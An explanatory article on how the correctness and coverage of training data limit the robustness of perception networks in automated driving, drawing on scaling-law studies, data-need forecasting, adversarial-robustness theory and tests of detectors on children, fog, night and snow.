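# How the integrity and sufficiency of training data limit the robustness of neural-network perception

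## What do "data integrity" and "data sufficiency" mean for a perception network?

A perception network is a deep neural network that turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (laser ranging) into a description of the surroundings, such as boxes around the pedestrians and vehicles in a street. Automated cars rely on such networks to detect what is in front of them. The network learns from examples. Engineers collect a large number of them with the right answers attached, and a training procedure adjusts the network until its answers come close to those. The examples therefore limit what the network can handle. They may be wrong, which is a failure of data integrity, or there may be too few of them or too few kinds, which is a failure of data sufficiency.

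### One image through training

A photograph shows a street with one pedestrian. An annotator has drawn a box around her and assigned it the class "pedestrian". The box and class together are the image's label. The network is a long chain of simple calculations whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given the photograph's pixels, it returns a box slightly too far to the left and a score of 0.3 for "pedestrian".

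A loss function measures the mismatch between this answer and the label as a single number. For the class, a common choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the score for the right class. Here that is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. A detector adds a second term for the misplaced box. The training procedure then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The network might now give the right class a score of 0.35 on the same photograph, which lowers the cross-entropy to 1.05. The procedure then moves on to the next image or, more usually, the next batch of images.

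Over the whole dataset, this procedure (supervised training) drives down the average loss:

L(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here θ stands for the weights, xᵢ for the i-th image, yᵢ for its label, f(xᵢ; θ) for the network's output, ℓ for the loss on that image, and N for the number of images.

The factor 1/N gives rare conditions little weight in the average loss. Suppose ten images in a dataset of a million show some unusual condition. The network has a loss of 0.1 on each ordinary image (a score of about 0.9 for the right class) and a loss of 5 on each of the ten (a score below 0.01). Together the ten add 10 × 5 / 1,000,000 = 0.00005 to an average of roughly 0.1. Eliminating their loss would lower the average only as much as reducing the loss on ordinary images by one part in two thousand. In batches of 64, one of the ten also appears only about once every 1,560 batches. A large network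 may well memorise all ten anyway, but that does little to help it recognise a new example of the condition on the road.

The formula doesn't account for the consequences of the network's errors. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) contrast it with safety engineers' definition of risk, which is exposure (how often a situation occurs) times severity (how bad the outcome is). The average loss accounts for exposure, since frequent situations fill more of the dataset, but it doesn't account for severity. Plain cross-entropy treats mistaking a person for road surface the same as mistaking a bus for a truck. Engineers have to add severity themselves, either by weighting the loss or by over-sampling the dangerous cases.

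One part in 100,000 is an invented figure, but some real conditions are only about ten times as common. In *Deep Neural Network Perception Models and Robust Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shafiee, Jeddi and colleagues (2020) say that thick fog makes up 0.01% of typical driving in North America, or one part in 10,000. They cite no source for the number, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

### The conditions of use, and how they drift

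Whether fog matters depends on where and when the car is meant to drive. The car industry uses the Society of Automotive Engineers' standard SAE J3016, which defines a driving system's operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions the system was designed for, including limits on weather, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. If a system designed for motorways fails on a mountain road, engineers learn little about its training data, because that road is outside its ODD. They learn more from a failure in fog if the ODD includes fog.

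Training data are a sample from that domain, taken by particular cameras in particular places and months. Training and testing both rest on the assumption that inputs in service will follow the same distribution, meaning that each kind of input will appear about as often as in the training data. Distribution shift is any departure from this. Some shifts develop over time, as seasons change, sensors age, and new things appear on the street. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which many detection datasets lack, so a detector would generally class their riders as pedestrians. Other shifts exist from the start, because the developers recorded with a different camera or in a different region, or generated part of the data artificially.

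Distribution shift makes test results less reliable as well as reducing performance. Shafiee and colleagues explain that developers need to know a network's error over the true distribution, but because that distribution is unknown, they can only measure error on the samples they have. A test set kept out of training gives a fair estimate of the true error only if its images come from the conditions in which the network will be used. If a car's perception network is trained and tested in one country and the car is sold in another, the network can have an excellent test score and still receive kinds of input that neither dataset contained.

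### How average precision scores a detector

That test score is usually average precision (AP), which combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the labelled box by at least a set threshold, often 0.5. This overlap is the intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

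Suppose a small test set contains four pedestrians and the detector returns five boxes. The evaluator ranks the boxes by score and works down the list. At each step, precision is the share of boxes checked so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the four pedestrians found so far.

| Rank | Score | What is in the box | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | pedestrian | 1/1 | 1/4 |
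| 2 | 0.90 | pedestrian | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 3 | 0.70 | dustbin | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 4 | 0.60 | pedestrian | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 0.30 | tree | 3/5 | 3/4 |

AP is the average, over all four pedestrians, of the precision at the point where the detector finds each one. The pedestrian it never finds counts as zero, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.69. The mean of the APs over all classes is mAP. Benchmarks use different overlap thresholds and smooth the precision values differently, so APs from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

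An AP score does not by itself show that a detector is safe. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through a traffic-sign detector for British roads and asks for a mean average precision of at least 0.90 on stop signs. This target is a proxy for three requirements on the component: it must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres on the car's path, it must almost never report a sign that is not there, and it must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Hawkins notes that the developer still has to justify inferring from the score that the component meets all three. Like the average loss, AP also ignores how dangerous each error is. In the example above, missing the pedestrian lowers AP by the same amount whether she is 100 metres away on the pavement or directly in front of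 the car.

### The dataset as specification

Conventional safety engineering starts from written requirements. These can specify much about a car, such as its braking distance, but not what a pedestrian looks like. People crouch, carry umbrellas, wear costumes and stand half hidden behind vans, and no rule about pixel values picks out all of them and nothing else. Abrecht and colleagues point out that the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite, and they regard the lack of an explicit specification as the reason neural networks suit such tasks.

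The dataset therefore serves as the specification. "The training data encodes the desired functionality", as Lydia Gauerhof, a research engineer at Bosch, wrote in the University of York's *Data suitability* (2021). She also describes the practical difficulties. If pedestrians in shorts are scarce in the data, the network is more likely to fail on them. If it often mistakes trees for pedestrians, the developers add more kinds of tree and retrain, then discover another false pattern, with no obvious place to stop.

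Some rules are written down, including a list of classes and instructions for annotators. Hawkins, for example, requires a box to enclose the entire sign even where something hides part of it. But these rules cover how to mark a sign that the annotator has already recognised, whereas the network learns to recognise signs only from examples. The examples therefore serve as its specification, so a wrong label is an error in that specification and a missing condition is an omission from it. Even a flawless dataset only partly determines the network's behaviour. Abrecht and colleagues note that two networks can perform equally well by their loss functions and have completely different weaknesses.

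### Integrity

Data integrity means that the data are correct and unaltered. For a perception network, this requires accurate labels, sound sensor records with the right timing, a known origin and no tampering. *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network of safety engineers, gives a similar definition: "correct, true and unaltered".

SCSC itself collects several competing definitions of integrity. The narrowest, from a standard for aeronautical data, requires only that nobody has corrupted or altered an item since its original entry or last authorised change. Under that definition, if an annotator labels a cyclist "pedestrian" and the database preserves the label, the label has perfect integrity. That is reasonable for storage engineers, but it leaves out labels that were wrong from the start, which do the damage in training because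 the network has no other source for the right answer.

Other authors use the word more broadly, for data quality in general. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) uses it in both senses. Its abstract calls dataset integrity fundamental to the safety of AI systems, apparently meaning quality as a whole, but the paper later lists integrity as one of nine properties, alongside accuracy and completeness. The list comes from ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). A claim that a dataset "has integrity" is therefore of little use unless its author specifies which sense is meant.

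### Sufficiency

Data sufficiency means having enough data, spread widely enough over the conditions of use, to achieve the required performance. Because it depends on that requirement, a dataset that is sufficient for a parking aid at walking pace may fall far short for a car at 100 km/h. Sufficiency has three components, and a dataset can have one without the others.

Quantity is the number of examples, in total and for each class or condition. A million frames of a sunny motorway is a large total, but it is useless for a city at night because it includes no examples of that condition. SCSC also lists a "Goldilocks" property, meaning that there should be neither too little data nor too much, partly for the sake of the people who have to check it.

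Completeness means that the dataset includes every kind of condition in the operational design domain. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example of an incomplete dataset, one without night images for a system that will drive at night. (SCSC uses the word to mean that no data has been lost, so a recording with no dropped frames would be complete even if it contained only daylight.) The number of conditions to cover grows quickly. Hawkins describes the sign detector's surroundings by six features (rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs), each in three or four grades, and asks for data on every viable combination. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations before removing the impossible ones. Including the 43 classes of sign in the original data raises the number to about 74,000, more than the roughly 52,000 images in the example dataset.

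Representativeness requires conditions to appear in the dataset as often as they do in use, unless the proportions are changed on purpose. One reason to change them is that the average loss follows frequency, so a network trained on data that mirrors the road will learn mostly about the most common things on it. Hawkins therefore asks for equal numbers of every sign in the training data, and gets there by discarding surplus speed-limit signs and merging several rare wildlife warnings into one class. After the merger, the network can no longer tell those warnings apart. Adding data for underrepresented cases may also change performance on the others, according to Abrecht and colleagues. Hawkins does not want this balance in the data used to verify the finished detector, and instead adds extra images of extreme conditions, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light.

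Integrity and sufficiency also interact, because labeling errors matter more when a condition has few examples. Two wrong labels in a million usually have little effect, but if both fall among the only ten images of a rare condition, a fifth of the network's examples of that condition are mislabeled.

### From a gap in the data to a hazard

A flaw in the data is several steps away from an accident, and car-safety engineers have a standard way of describing the steps. It comes from ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), numbered ISO 21448. The standard deals with hazards in a system where nothing has broken, but where the specification or the performance falls short of what the situation demands; it calls such a shortfall a functional insufficiency. Abrecht and colleagues put one link in front of the standard's chain, the source of the weakness, which they call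 a safety concern. Their example is a road sign that requires drivers to stop and that the network has never seen:

1. Source of the weakness: the training data contained no similar signs.
2. Functional insufficiency: the network does not generalise to signs of this kind, although they belong to its domain.
3. Triggering condition: the car comes to such a sign.
4. Output insufficiency: the network fails to recognise it correctly.
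5. Hazardous behaviour: the system does not realise that it should stop.

The chain of events can stop at any step. The network may still classify an unfamiliar sign correctly, because missing data make errors more likely but not certain. It may also mistake the sign for another that requires stopping, so the car still stops even though the output is wrong.

Abrecht and colleagues offer the chain as a way to sort causes, and they report no measurements of how often each link holds. Sorting causes is useful because failures that look identical can need different fixes. In their other example, a network misses a stop sign because somebody has placed an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead the network, in the scene. To the driver, this looks the same as missing an unfamiliar sign, but training on more pictures of unfamiliar signs would not help. Training on such attacks or adding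 a second type of sensor might.

The rest of the vehicle can also catch an error before it becomes dangerous. A camera films each sign in many frames, which is why Hawkins can accept a detector with a 5% miss rate. If the misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be about one in ten trillion. But misses caused by a gap in the training data are not independent, because a network that never learned a sign is liable to miss it in every frame.

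## How much training data does a given accuracy need?

A network's error usually falls as its training set grows, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Researchers describe the decline with a power law:

E(n) = E∞ + a · n^(−b)

Here n is the number of training examples and E(n) is the test error of a network trained on them. E∞ is the floor, the error that would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind, because some images are ambiguous, some labels are wrong, or the network is too small to do better. The second term is the reducible error. The constant a sets its size, and the exponent b sets how fast it shrinks as n grows.

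Multiplying the data by k multiplies the reducible error by k^(−b), so halving it takes k = 2^(1/b) times the data. With b = 0.5 that is four times, and with b = 0.25 it is sixteen. Suppose a network trained on 10,000 images has an error of 12%, of which 4 percentage points are floor:

| Target error | Reducible part | Images needed if b = 0.5 | Images needed if b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8 points | 10,000 | 10,000 |
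| 8% | 4 points | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| 6% | 2 points | 160,000 | 2.56 million |
| 5% | 1 point | 640,000 | 41 million |
| 4% | 0 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

Developers can also solve the formula for n to find the dataset size needed for a target error E*: n = ((E* − E∞) / a)^(−1/b). *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) proposes this for planning, after fitting the curve to networks trained on between 5,000 and a million satellite images. The fit excludes some failed training runs, so it describes how error changes with more data when training goes well.

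The error floor depends partly on the size of the network. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, lists a 2019 formula by Rosenfeld and colleagues with one term that shrinks as the amount of data grows and another that shrinks as the network grows. The exponent has to be measured for each task, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that such exponents are not necessarily universal and that the form of the curve may be an artefact of how researchers fit it. The formula also assumes that new examples come from the same mix as the old ones.

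### NVIDIA's 8,192 hours of driving

Public driving datasets are too small to extend such a curve very far, so the longest curves come from companies. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used more than 8,000 hours of NVIDIA's own recordings, covering over 400,000 km in more than ten countries. They trained the same network on ten datasets of 16 to 8,192 hours, each containing the previous one and twice as long.

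The network is end-to-end, meaning it predicts a driving path directly from camera images without first outputting a set of detected objects. It receives an image, the car's speed, acceleration and jerk, and a command such as "turn", and predicts where the car will be over the next three seconds. The main score is the final displacement error, which is the distance between the predicted position at three seconds and the position the human driver reached.

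To prevent drives through the same street from ending up in both training and test data, the team divided the map into cells about 50 metres across and linked any two recording sessions that had passed through the same cell. They then assigned whole groups of linked sessions to training (96%), validation (2%) or testing (2%). They also kept the mix of conditions close to a fixed target at every dataset size, including 52% urban roads, 36% motorway, 9% night and 5% snow or ice. They used more training passes for smaller datasets, from two for the largest to twenty for the smallest, so that models trained on less data were not undertrained.

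Naumann and colleagues compared four formulas: a plain power law with no floor, the power law with a floor given above, one with an added term that lets small and large datasets behave differently, and one that extends the version with a floor by two parameters. They fitted each formula to the results up to 512 hours and checked it against the results at 1,024 and 2,048 hours. The plain power law did not capture the bend in the curve. The version with a floor did best overall and for lane keeping and lane changes, while the third formula did best for turns.

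With all ten points included, the exponent for the overall error was about 0.4, so halving the reducible part takes nearly six times the data. But on the fitted curve, only about 7% of the error remaining at 8,192 hours is reducible. Naumann and colleagues estimate that improving on the 8,192-hour result by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, by 3% about 29,000, and by 5% about 273,000, or 33 times all the data they had. A 5% improvement has to remove roughly three quarters of the reducible error. A 10% improvement would have to remove more than all of it, so this network can't reach it with any amount of similar data.

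Replacing the image encoder increased the network from 18.4 to 31.5 million weights, and the larger network matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours of data, 63% less than the smaller one needed. Adding two cameras did not change the overall error with datasets of up to 1,024 hours, because most driving is lane keeping, but at 512 hours it improved lane changes and turns by 4–5%.

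These results are all open-loop, meaning that an evaluator compares the network's predicted path with the recording and the prediction never moves the car. In a closed-loop test, the network drives a simulated car and has to deal with the results of its own errors. The team ran two motorway scenarios with little traffic and measured how far the car travelled before leaving the drivable area. That distance grew with the training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at around one kilometre. Using 32 times more data did not increase it, nor did making the images look more like the simulator's or enlarging the part of the network that plans the path.

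Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to distribution shift. Human drivers rarely drift towards the edge of the road, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from it, but a network that makes small errors regularly ends up there. More recordings of good driving add few examples of recovery. Naumann and colleagues tested two scenarios in one simulator, which is weak evidence for a general limit, and they would have preferred tests on real cars.

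### Trajectory error and safe driving

A Chinese group that includes the carmaker Li Auto found a similar split with more data and a different design. For *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), Zheng, Yang and colleagues collected about four million driving demonstrations, some 30,000 hours, and trained networks on subsets of 10,000 or more. Their network uses lidar as well as cameras, and it learns to predict maps, obstacles and the motion of other vehicles while planning a path. Its average trajectory error followed a power law with an exponent of 0.188, so halving the error would take about forty times the data.

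The two exponents are not comparable, although that figure looks much worse than NVIDIA's sixfold. Zheng and colleagues fitted a curve with no floor, so their single exponent includes all of the flattening, whereas the exponent of 0.4 applies only to the error above the floor.

The closed-loop test scored driving on five criteria in 100 recorded scenes rebuilt as three-dimensional simulations. Navigation and efficiency improved steadily with more data. Obedience to traffic rules improved unevenly. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but their gains slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. The closed-loop scenes were not matched to the open-loop ones, as the paper acknowledges, so some of the difference may come from the choice of scenes.

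Zheng and colleagues' result on the mix of data is more useful to a developer. They sorted two million demonstrations into 23 types and chose two on which the network did badly, both involving side roads. They then added examples of these types while holding the total constant. For the rarer type, increasing the number of examples from 643 to 2,569 reduced the average error from 0.786 to 0.593 metres, about a quarter. For the other, increasing it from 4,972 to 21,836 reduced the error by a third. By their power law, quadrupling the entire dataset would reduce the average error by 23%. So adding fewer than 2,000 demonstrations of the rarer type reduced the error on that type by about as much as adding six million unselected ones would be expected to reduce the average error.

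The benefit of more data also depends on what the network has to predict during training. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained large driving models on 70,000, 700,000 and 70 million frames. When one model learned only from the driver's path, the last hundredfold increase in data reduced its error only from 1.54 to 1.48 metres. When it also had to predict camera images, its error fell from 1.60 to 1.06 metres. A second model, which encoded images differently, kept improving without the extra task, so a plateau in one model is weak evidence that the data contain no more useful information.

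These studies all score driving as a whole and don't measure perception separately, so a plateau could come from the planning. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to suspect that it often does. Its driving policies receive the positions of other vehicles directly, so they don't have to interpret images, yet the closed-loop scores of the policy that imitated human drivers still levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. A policy trained by trial and error in simulation had far fewer collisions than the imitation policy, with at most 10,000 scenes. The split between open-loop and closed-loop results isn't universal. Jeon and colleagues report that *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh and colleagues, 2025) found closer agreement between the two.

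### Object detection on its own

The best evidence on detection alone comes from the driverless-taxi operator Waymo. In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors with 25 to 483 million weights to draw three-dimensional boxes around road users from lidar, camera and radar data. The largest training set, collected in more than ten American cities, had about 51 million examples, each from a different ten-second stretch of driving.

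Labelling that much data by hand would be too expensive for any company. Waymo's annotators labelled a subset, and the team used it to train a labelling network. Unlike a detector in a moving car, this network can use later frames as well as earlier ones. It labelled the rest of the data, and training used only those of its boxes with a confidence score of at least 0.3.

More data reduced the loss for every size of detector, but with diminishing returns, and the results did not follow the clean scaling laws known from language models. Li, Huang and colleagues attribute this to labels that can be no better than the network that produced them and to driving footage that repeats itself even across separate stretches of road, but they tested neither explanation. Both are plausible, and both would mean that the 51 million examples contain much less information than the same number of varied, accurately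 labeled ones. For a fixed amount of computing, they still got a lower loss from a smaller detector with more data than from a larger detector with less.

A further experiment supports the idea that label quality matters. The team evaluated the 96-million-weight detector on a public benchmark, using a variant of average precision that also accounts for the direction each object faces. Trained only on the benchmark's own data, the detector scored 66.8. Training first on the machine-labelled examples raised this to 71.5, and a further stage on 600,000 human-labelled segments raised it to 75.7. The human-labelled stage thus added almost as much as the machine-labelled one with about one-eightieth of the examples. However, the second stage built on the first and used a different training schedule, so the two gains aren't directly comparable.

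*Self-Supervised Pre-training with Combined Datasets for 3D Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports steady gains from adding unlabelled recordings at the much smaller scale of public datasets. These gains fit the early, steep part of the curve, so they are consistent with the flattening that Waymo found with more data.

### Estimating the amount in advance

A developer usually has a small dataset, a network that falls short of its target, and a budget to plan. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. The developer trains the network on several subsets of the existing data, fits a curve to the scores, and finds the dataset size at which the curve reaches the target. The developer then collects enough data to reach that size and trains the network again. If it still falls short, the developer adds the new score to the curve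 and repeats the process.

The curve is usually nearly flat near the target accuracy, so a small error in predicted accuracy becomes a large error in the amount of data. In the table at the start, with b = 0.25, a developer who allows 8 points of reducible error when the true limit is 7 will collect too little data by a factor of (8/7)^4, or about 1.7. Mahmood and colleagues found the same problem on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Reaching 67% accuracy took 900,000 images. Curves fitted to the first 600,000 predicted the accuracy with 900,000 to within 1 to 6 points, but their estimates of the number of images needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000.

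Early estimates also tend to be too low. Mahmood and colleagues simulated data collection for classification, detection and segmentation (labelling every pixel), generally starting from 10% of each dataset. With a single round of collection, the power law underestimated the requirement in every case except PASCAL VOC, a detection benchmark where they started from 20%. In the worst cases, the simulation collected only 43% of the data needed to reach the target on ImageNet and 56% for three-dimensional detection on nuScenes, a driving dataset.

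Small datasets cover only the steep part of the error curve, where the floor is hard to see. A curve fitted to Naumann and colleagues' five smallest datasets, up to 256 hours, put the floor at zero and predicted an error of 0.69 metres at 8,192 hours, where the actual error was 0.91. Adding the 512-hour result raised the estimated floor to 0.79 metres. The new curve predicted 0.89 metres at 8,192 hours, only about 3% too low, but it still implied that 4,100 hours would be enough to reach 0.91. Even after fitting all the results up to 2,048 hours, the team predicted that 4,793 hours would reach the error that actually took 8,192. They predicted 2,789 hours for turns and overestimated only for lane changes, at 10,000 hours.

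A better-fitting formula does not solve the problem. In Mahmood and colleagues' tests, a curve based on the arctangent function predicted ImageNet accuracy best from 10% of the data, but using it to plan would have meant collecting about 4.5 million images in the first round, five times too many. They recommend keeping one of the optimistic formulas and aiming above the target by a margin learned from an earlier task whose full curve is known. When they learned the margin from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and allowed up to five rounds of collection, their simulations mostly ended with one to two times the minimum amount of data. Collecting in several rounds is essential to this result. With a single round and a margin learned from CIFAR-10 for that case, using the power law would have meant collecting more than twenty times the data needed for a segmentation task on nuScenes.

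The simulations hold the network and the mix of data constant, which real projects rarely do. Researchers have since tried to improve the forecast itself. Naumann and colleagues mention probabilistic models and estimators that learn from the curves of previous tasks, but their own results suggest that forecasts are still too optimistic.

Medical researchers face the same problem, with mixed results. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) reports that extrapolations from pilot data vary in accuracy, and cites better results when researchers add similar data from elsewhere. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) found that, for chest X-rays, the slope of the curve at just 50 training examples correlated strongly with final performance. But final performance is easier to predict than the number of images needed to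 reach it. As the driving results show, a forecast can be close on accuracy and still be wrong by half on the number of images.

### Why resisting an adversary can take more data

These curves all measure error on unaltered inputs. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to many pixels, chosen to make a network fail. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that learning to withstand such changes can take far more examples than learning to be accurate without them.

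Their argument uses a simplified model called the Gaussian model. Each "image" is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes. Images in the first class are a fixed pattern θ plus random noise, and images in the second are the same pattern with its signs reversed, plus noise. The noise in each number is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

Suppose that d is 10,000, every entry of θ is either +1 or −1, and σ is 5.8. Each entry of an image is then only a weak clue to its class. A learner can combine these clues by taking one labelled example as a template, multiplying a new image by it entry by entry, adding up the results, and choosing the class from the sign of the total. On average the pattern contributes 10,000 to the total, with random variation of about 3,400, so one example is enough to keep the error rate at about 0.2%.

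An adversary may now change every number by up to 0.5, far less than the noise. The best attack shifts each number in the direction opposite to the sign of the matching template entry, which lowers the total by 0.5 times the sum of the entries' absolute values. Because the template is mostly noise, those values average about 4.7 instead of 1, so the attack removes around 23,000 from a total of 10,000 and the classifier fails on almost every image. Averaging 16 examples cancels much of the template's noise, so the attack removes only about 7,000 and the error returns to roughly 0.2%.

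The gap grows with the dimension d. If the noise variance σ² rises in proportion to √d, one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy at any image size, but the number needed to withstand the attack grows roughly as √d.

Another method might do better than averaging, so the proof has to cover every possible method. It treats the pattern θ as random and bounds how well any method could estimate it from n examples. With few examples, the best estimate of each entry is close to zero. If every estimate is smaller than the change the adversary is allowed to make, the adversary can subtract the estimated pattern from each image. Given only the examples, the two classes then look identical, and no method can do better than chance. Avoiding this takes a number of examples proportional to √d, apart from a logarithmic factor.

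The theorem shows that such a gap is possible, but it does not give a figure for a pedestrian detector, because real images are not patterns in independent noise. In the theorem's model, the additional examples do not need human labels. A template made from one labelled example classifies 99.8% of unaltered images correctly, so it can be used to label the other examples. Averaging those gives almost the same protection as averaging human-labelled examples.

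## How well does a network handle conditions it rarely or never saw in training?

A learning curve gives the average error over a whole test set, so a network's error can match the curve even if the network does badly on a condition that appears in only a few test images. If the training data included a few examples of that condition, developers can ask how much more data would help, but if it included none, the network has to rely on what it learned from other conditions.

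Abrecht and colleagues list both rare and missing conditions as ways a dataset can fall short of the operational design domain. They warn that a detector may never predict very rare objects as accurately as common ones.

Whether a condition is rare or absent depends on how narrow its definition is. For example, a dataset from a German city contains thousands of cars but perhaps no cars longer than five metres, such as full-size American pick-up trucks.

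A network may also do poorly on an unusual condition because the condition itself is difficult. A pedestrian in dense fog is hard for any network to detect, however many foggy images it has trained on. Researchers have often found it hard to separate the effect of this difficulty from the effect of scarce training data.

### Rare concepts in web images

Measuring the effect of rarity takes a dataset in which some things appear a handful of times and others hundreds of thousands of times, as in image collections from the web. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) used such collections in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* to study CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with their captions. Given a photograph and a list of class names, CLIP picks the name that fits best. Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification because the model has had no labelled examples for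 that particular test. It may still have seen many captioned pictures of the same things, and Udandarao and colleagues set out to count them.

Researchers took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, including objects such as "goldfish" and activities such as "brushing teeth", and looked for each one in five training sets of 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. They searched an index of the captions for each concept and used an image-tagging network to find it in the pictures. They counted a pair only if the concept appeared in both, because web captions often describe something other than the picture. In 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and the image had no concept in common.

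Udandarao and colleagues then compared these counts with the scores of 10 CLIP models and 24 models that generate images from text. In every comparison the relation was roughly log-linear. For classification, that means:

accuracy ≈ α + β · log₁₀(number of training examples of the concept)

Each tenfold increase in examples raises accuracy by β percentage points. If β is 10 and a model is right 40% of the time on concepts with 100 examples, it will be right 50% of the time on concepts with 1,000 examples, 60% with 10,000 and 70% with 100,000. The first ten-point gain requires 900 more examples, and the last requires 90,000 more.

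This trend compares concepts within one dataset, unlike the power laws for total dataset size. The straight line must eventually flatten because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. It can be used to predict accuracy for rare conditions but not absent ones, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

Each point on the line is an average over many concepts with similar counts, and a network's performance on a single rare concept can be much better or worse than expected from its count. Rare concepts may also be inherently harder to recognize. For example, the web has fewer pictures of tropical kingbirds than of dogs, and a kingbird is easier to confuse with its relatives.

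Udandarao and colleagues ran two checks on other explanations for the log-linear trend. In the first, they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, which reduced accuracy substantially but did not remove the trend. In the second, they examined models trained on 30 million artificial image-caption pairs with a deliberately different mix of concepts, and the trend still held. This second result is some evidence that difficulty is not the whole explanation, since a difficult concept should stay difficult however often it appears. Neither check changed how often one concept appeared while keeping the others fixed. Zheng and colleagues came closer in their driving experiment, where adding examples of a rare side-road situation reduced the error on it.

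### Why do detectors miss children?

Children are a small minority of the pedestrians in street datasets, and detectors miss them more often than adults. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight ready-made detectors on 8,311 street images. Two annotators marked pedestrians as adult or child, leaving out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden, so the remaining pedestrians were easier to detect. The researchers measured the miss rate, which is the share of labelled pedestrians whose boxes did not overlap any detection by more than half.

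On average, the eight detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. All eight missed children more often, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The ratio of the child miss rate to the adult miss rate was largest for the best detectors. Faster R-CNN, a widely used general detector, missed 26.1% of children and 5.2% of adults, a fivefold difference. PRNet, a detector designed specifically for pedestrians, missed 61.3% of children and 44.7% of adults. At night, the average miss rates were 63.2% for children and 37.7% for adults, though the night-only dataset had only 68 labelled children.

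The obvious explanation for why the detectors miss children more often is that too few children appeared in their training images. Only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians with an age label, about 3%, were children, and training images from similar streets probably have a similar share. Li and colleagues suggest instead that children are harder to detect because they are smaller and so fill fewer pixels. They found that the boxes of children and of missed pedestrians were all within 400 pixels high and 200 wide. This fits the size explanation but does little to test it, because distant adults also have small boxes.

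Li and colleagues also randomly discarded up to 80% of the adults from the test images to check whether the imbalance between adults and children affected their result. The gap barely changed. But random removal should not change the share of adults that an unchanged detector misses, so this check can't show whether a lack of children in training caused the gap.

The figures for skin tone suggest that being a minority in the data does not always produce a gap in miss rates. In one of the datasets, the average miss rate was 29.7% for the 789 labelled pedestrians with dark skin and 30.2% for the 2,724 with light skin. However, pedestrians with dark skin made up 22% of this group, a much larger minority than 3%, and these counts again come from the test images.

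Comparing children with adults whose bounding boxes are equally tall would help to separate the two explanations, as would retraining the same detector with more images of children to see whether the gap shrinks. Li and colleagues did neither, and both explanations could be partly right. The answer affects what a developer should buy, because more images of children would address scarcity, whereas a higher-resolution camera would help more with size.

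### Fog, snow and darkness

To test a detector on unfamiliar weather, researchers can train it only on clear images and then test it on images with other weather. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) built an early benchmark of this kind in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. They applied 15 artificial corruptions, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to the test images of three existing detection datasets, at five strengths each. Developers who use the benchmark are not allowed to train on those corruptions.

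Michaelis and colleagues also tested more realistic changes, including night and snow in real driving footage. The table gives results for Faster R-CNN. AP here is averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it is lower than AP at a single threshold of 0.5.

| Training images | Test images | AP in training conditions | AP in new conditions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear street scenes | 15 artificial corruptions, averaged | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |
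| Clear street scenes | Dense artificial fog | 36.4 | 18.7 | 51% |
| Daytime driving | Night | 30.0 | 21.5 | 72% |
| Driving in clear weather | Snow | 27.8 | 23.6 | 85% |
| Driving in clear weather | Rain | 27.8 | 27.6 | 99% |

Many of the images labelled "rainy" show only a wet road, which makes the result for rain less reassuring. In the densest fog, by contrast, only about a third of the light from an object 50 metres away reaches the camera.

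How much a corruption changes an image's pixels is a poor guide to how much it harms a network's performance. Fog alters almost every pixel but preserves the local pattern of edges, while one type of noise alters only a few pixels and does far more harm. Training on one corruption, such as fog, may not prepare a network for another, such as snow. Michaelis and colleagues cite experiments by Geirhos and colleagues (2018) in which a classifier trained further on one corruption did no better on the others.

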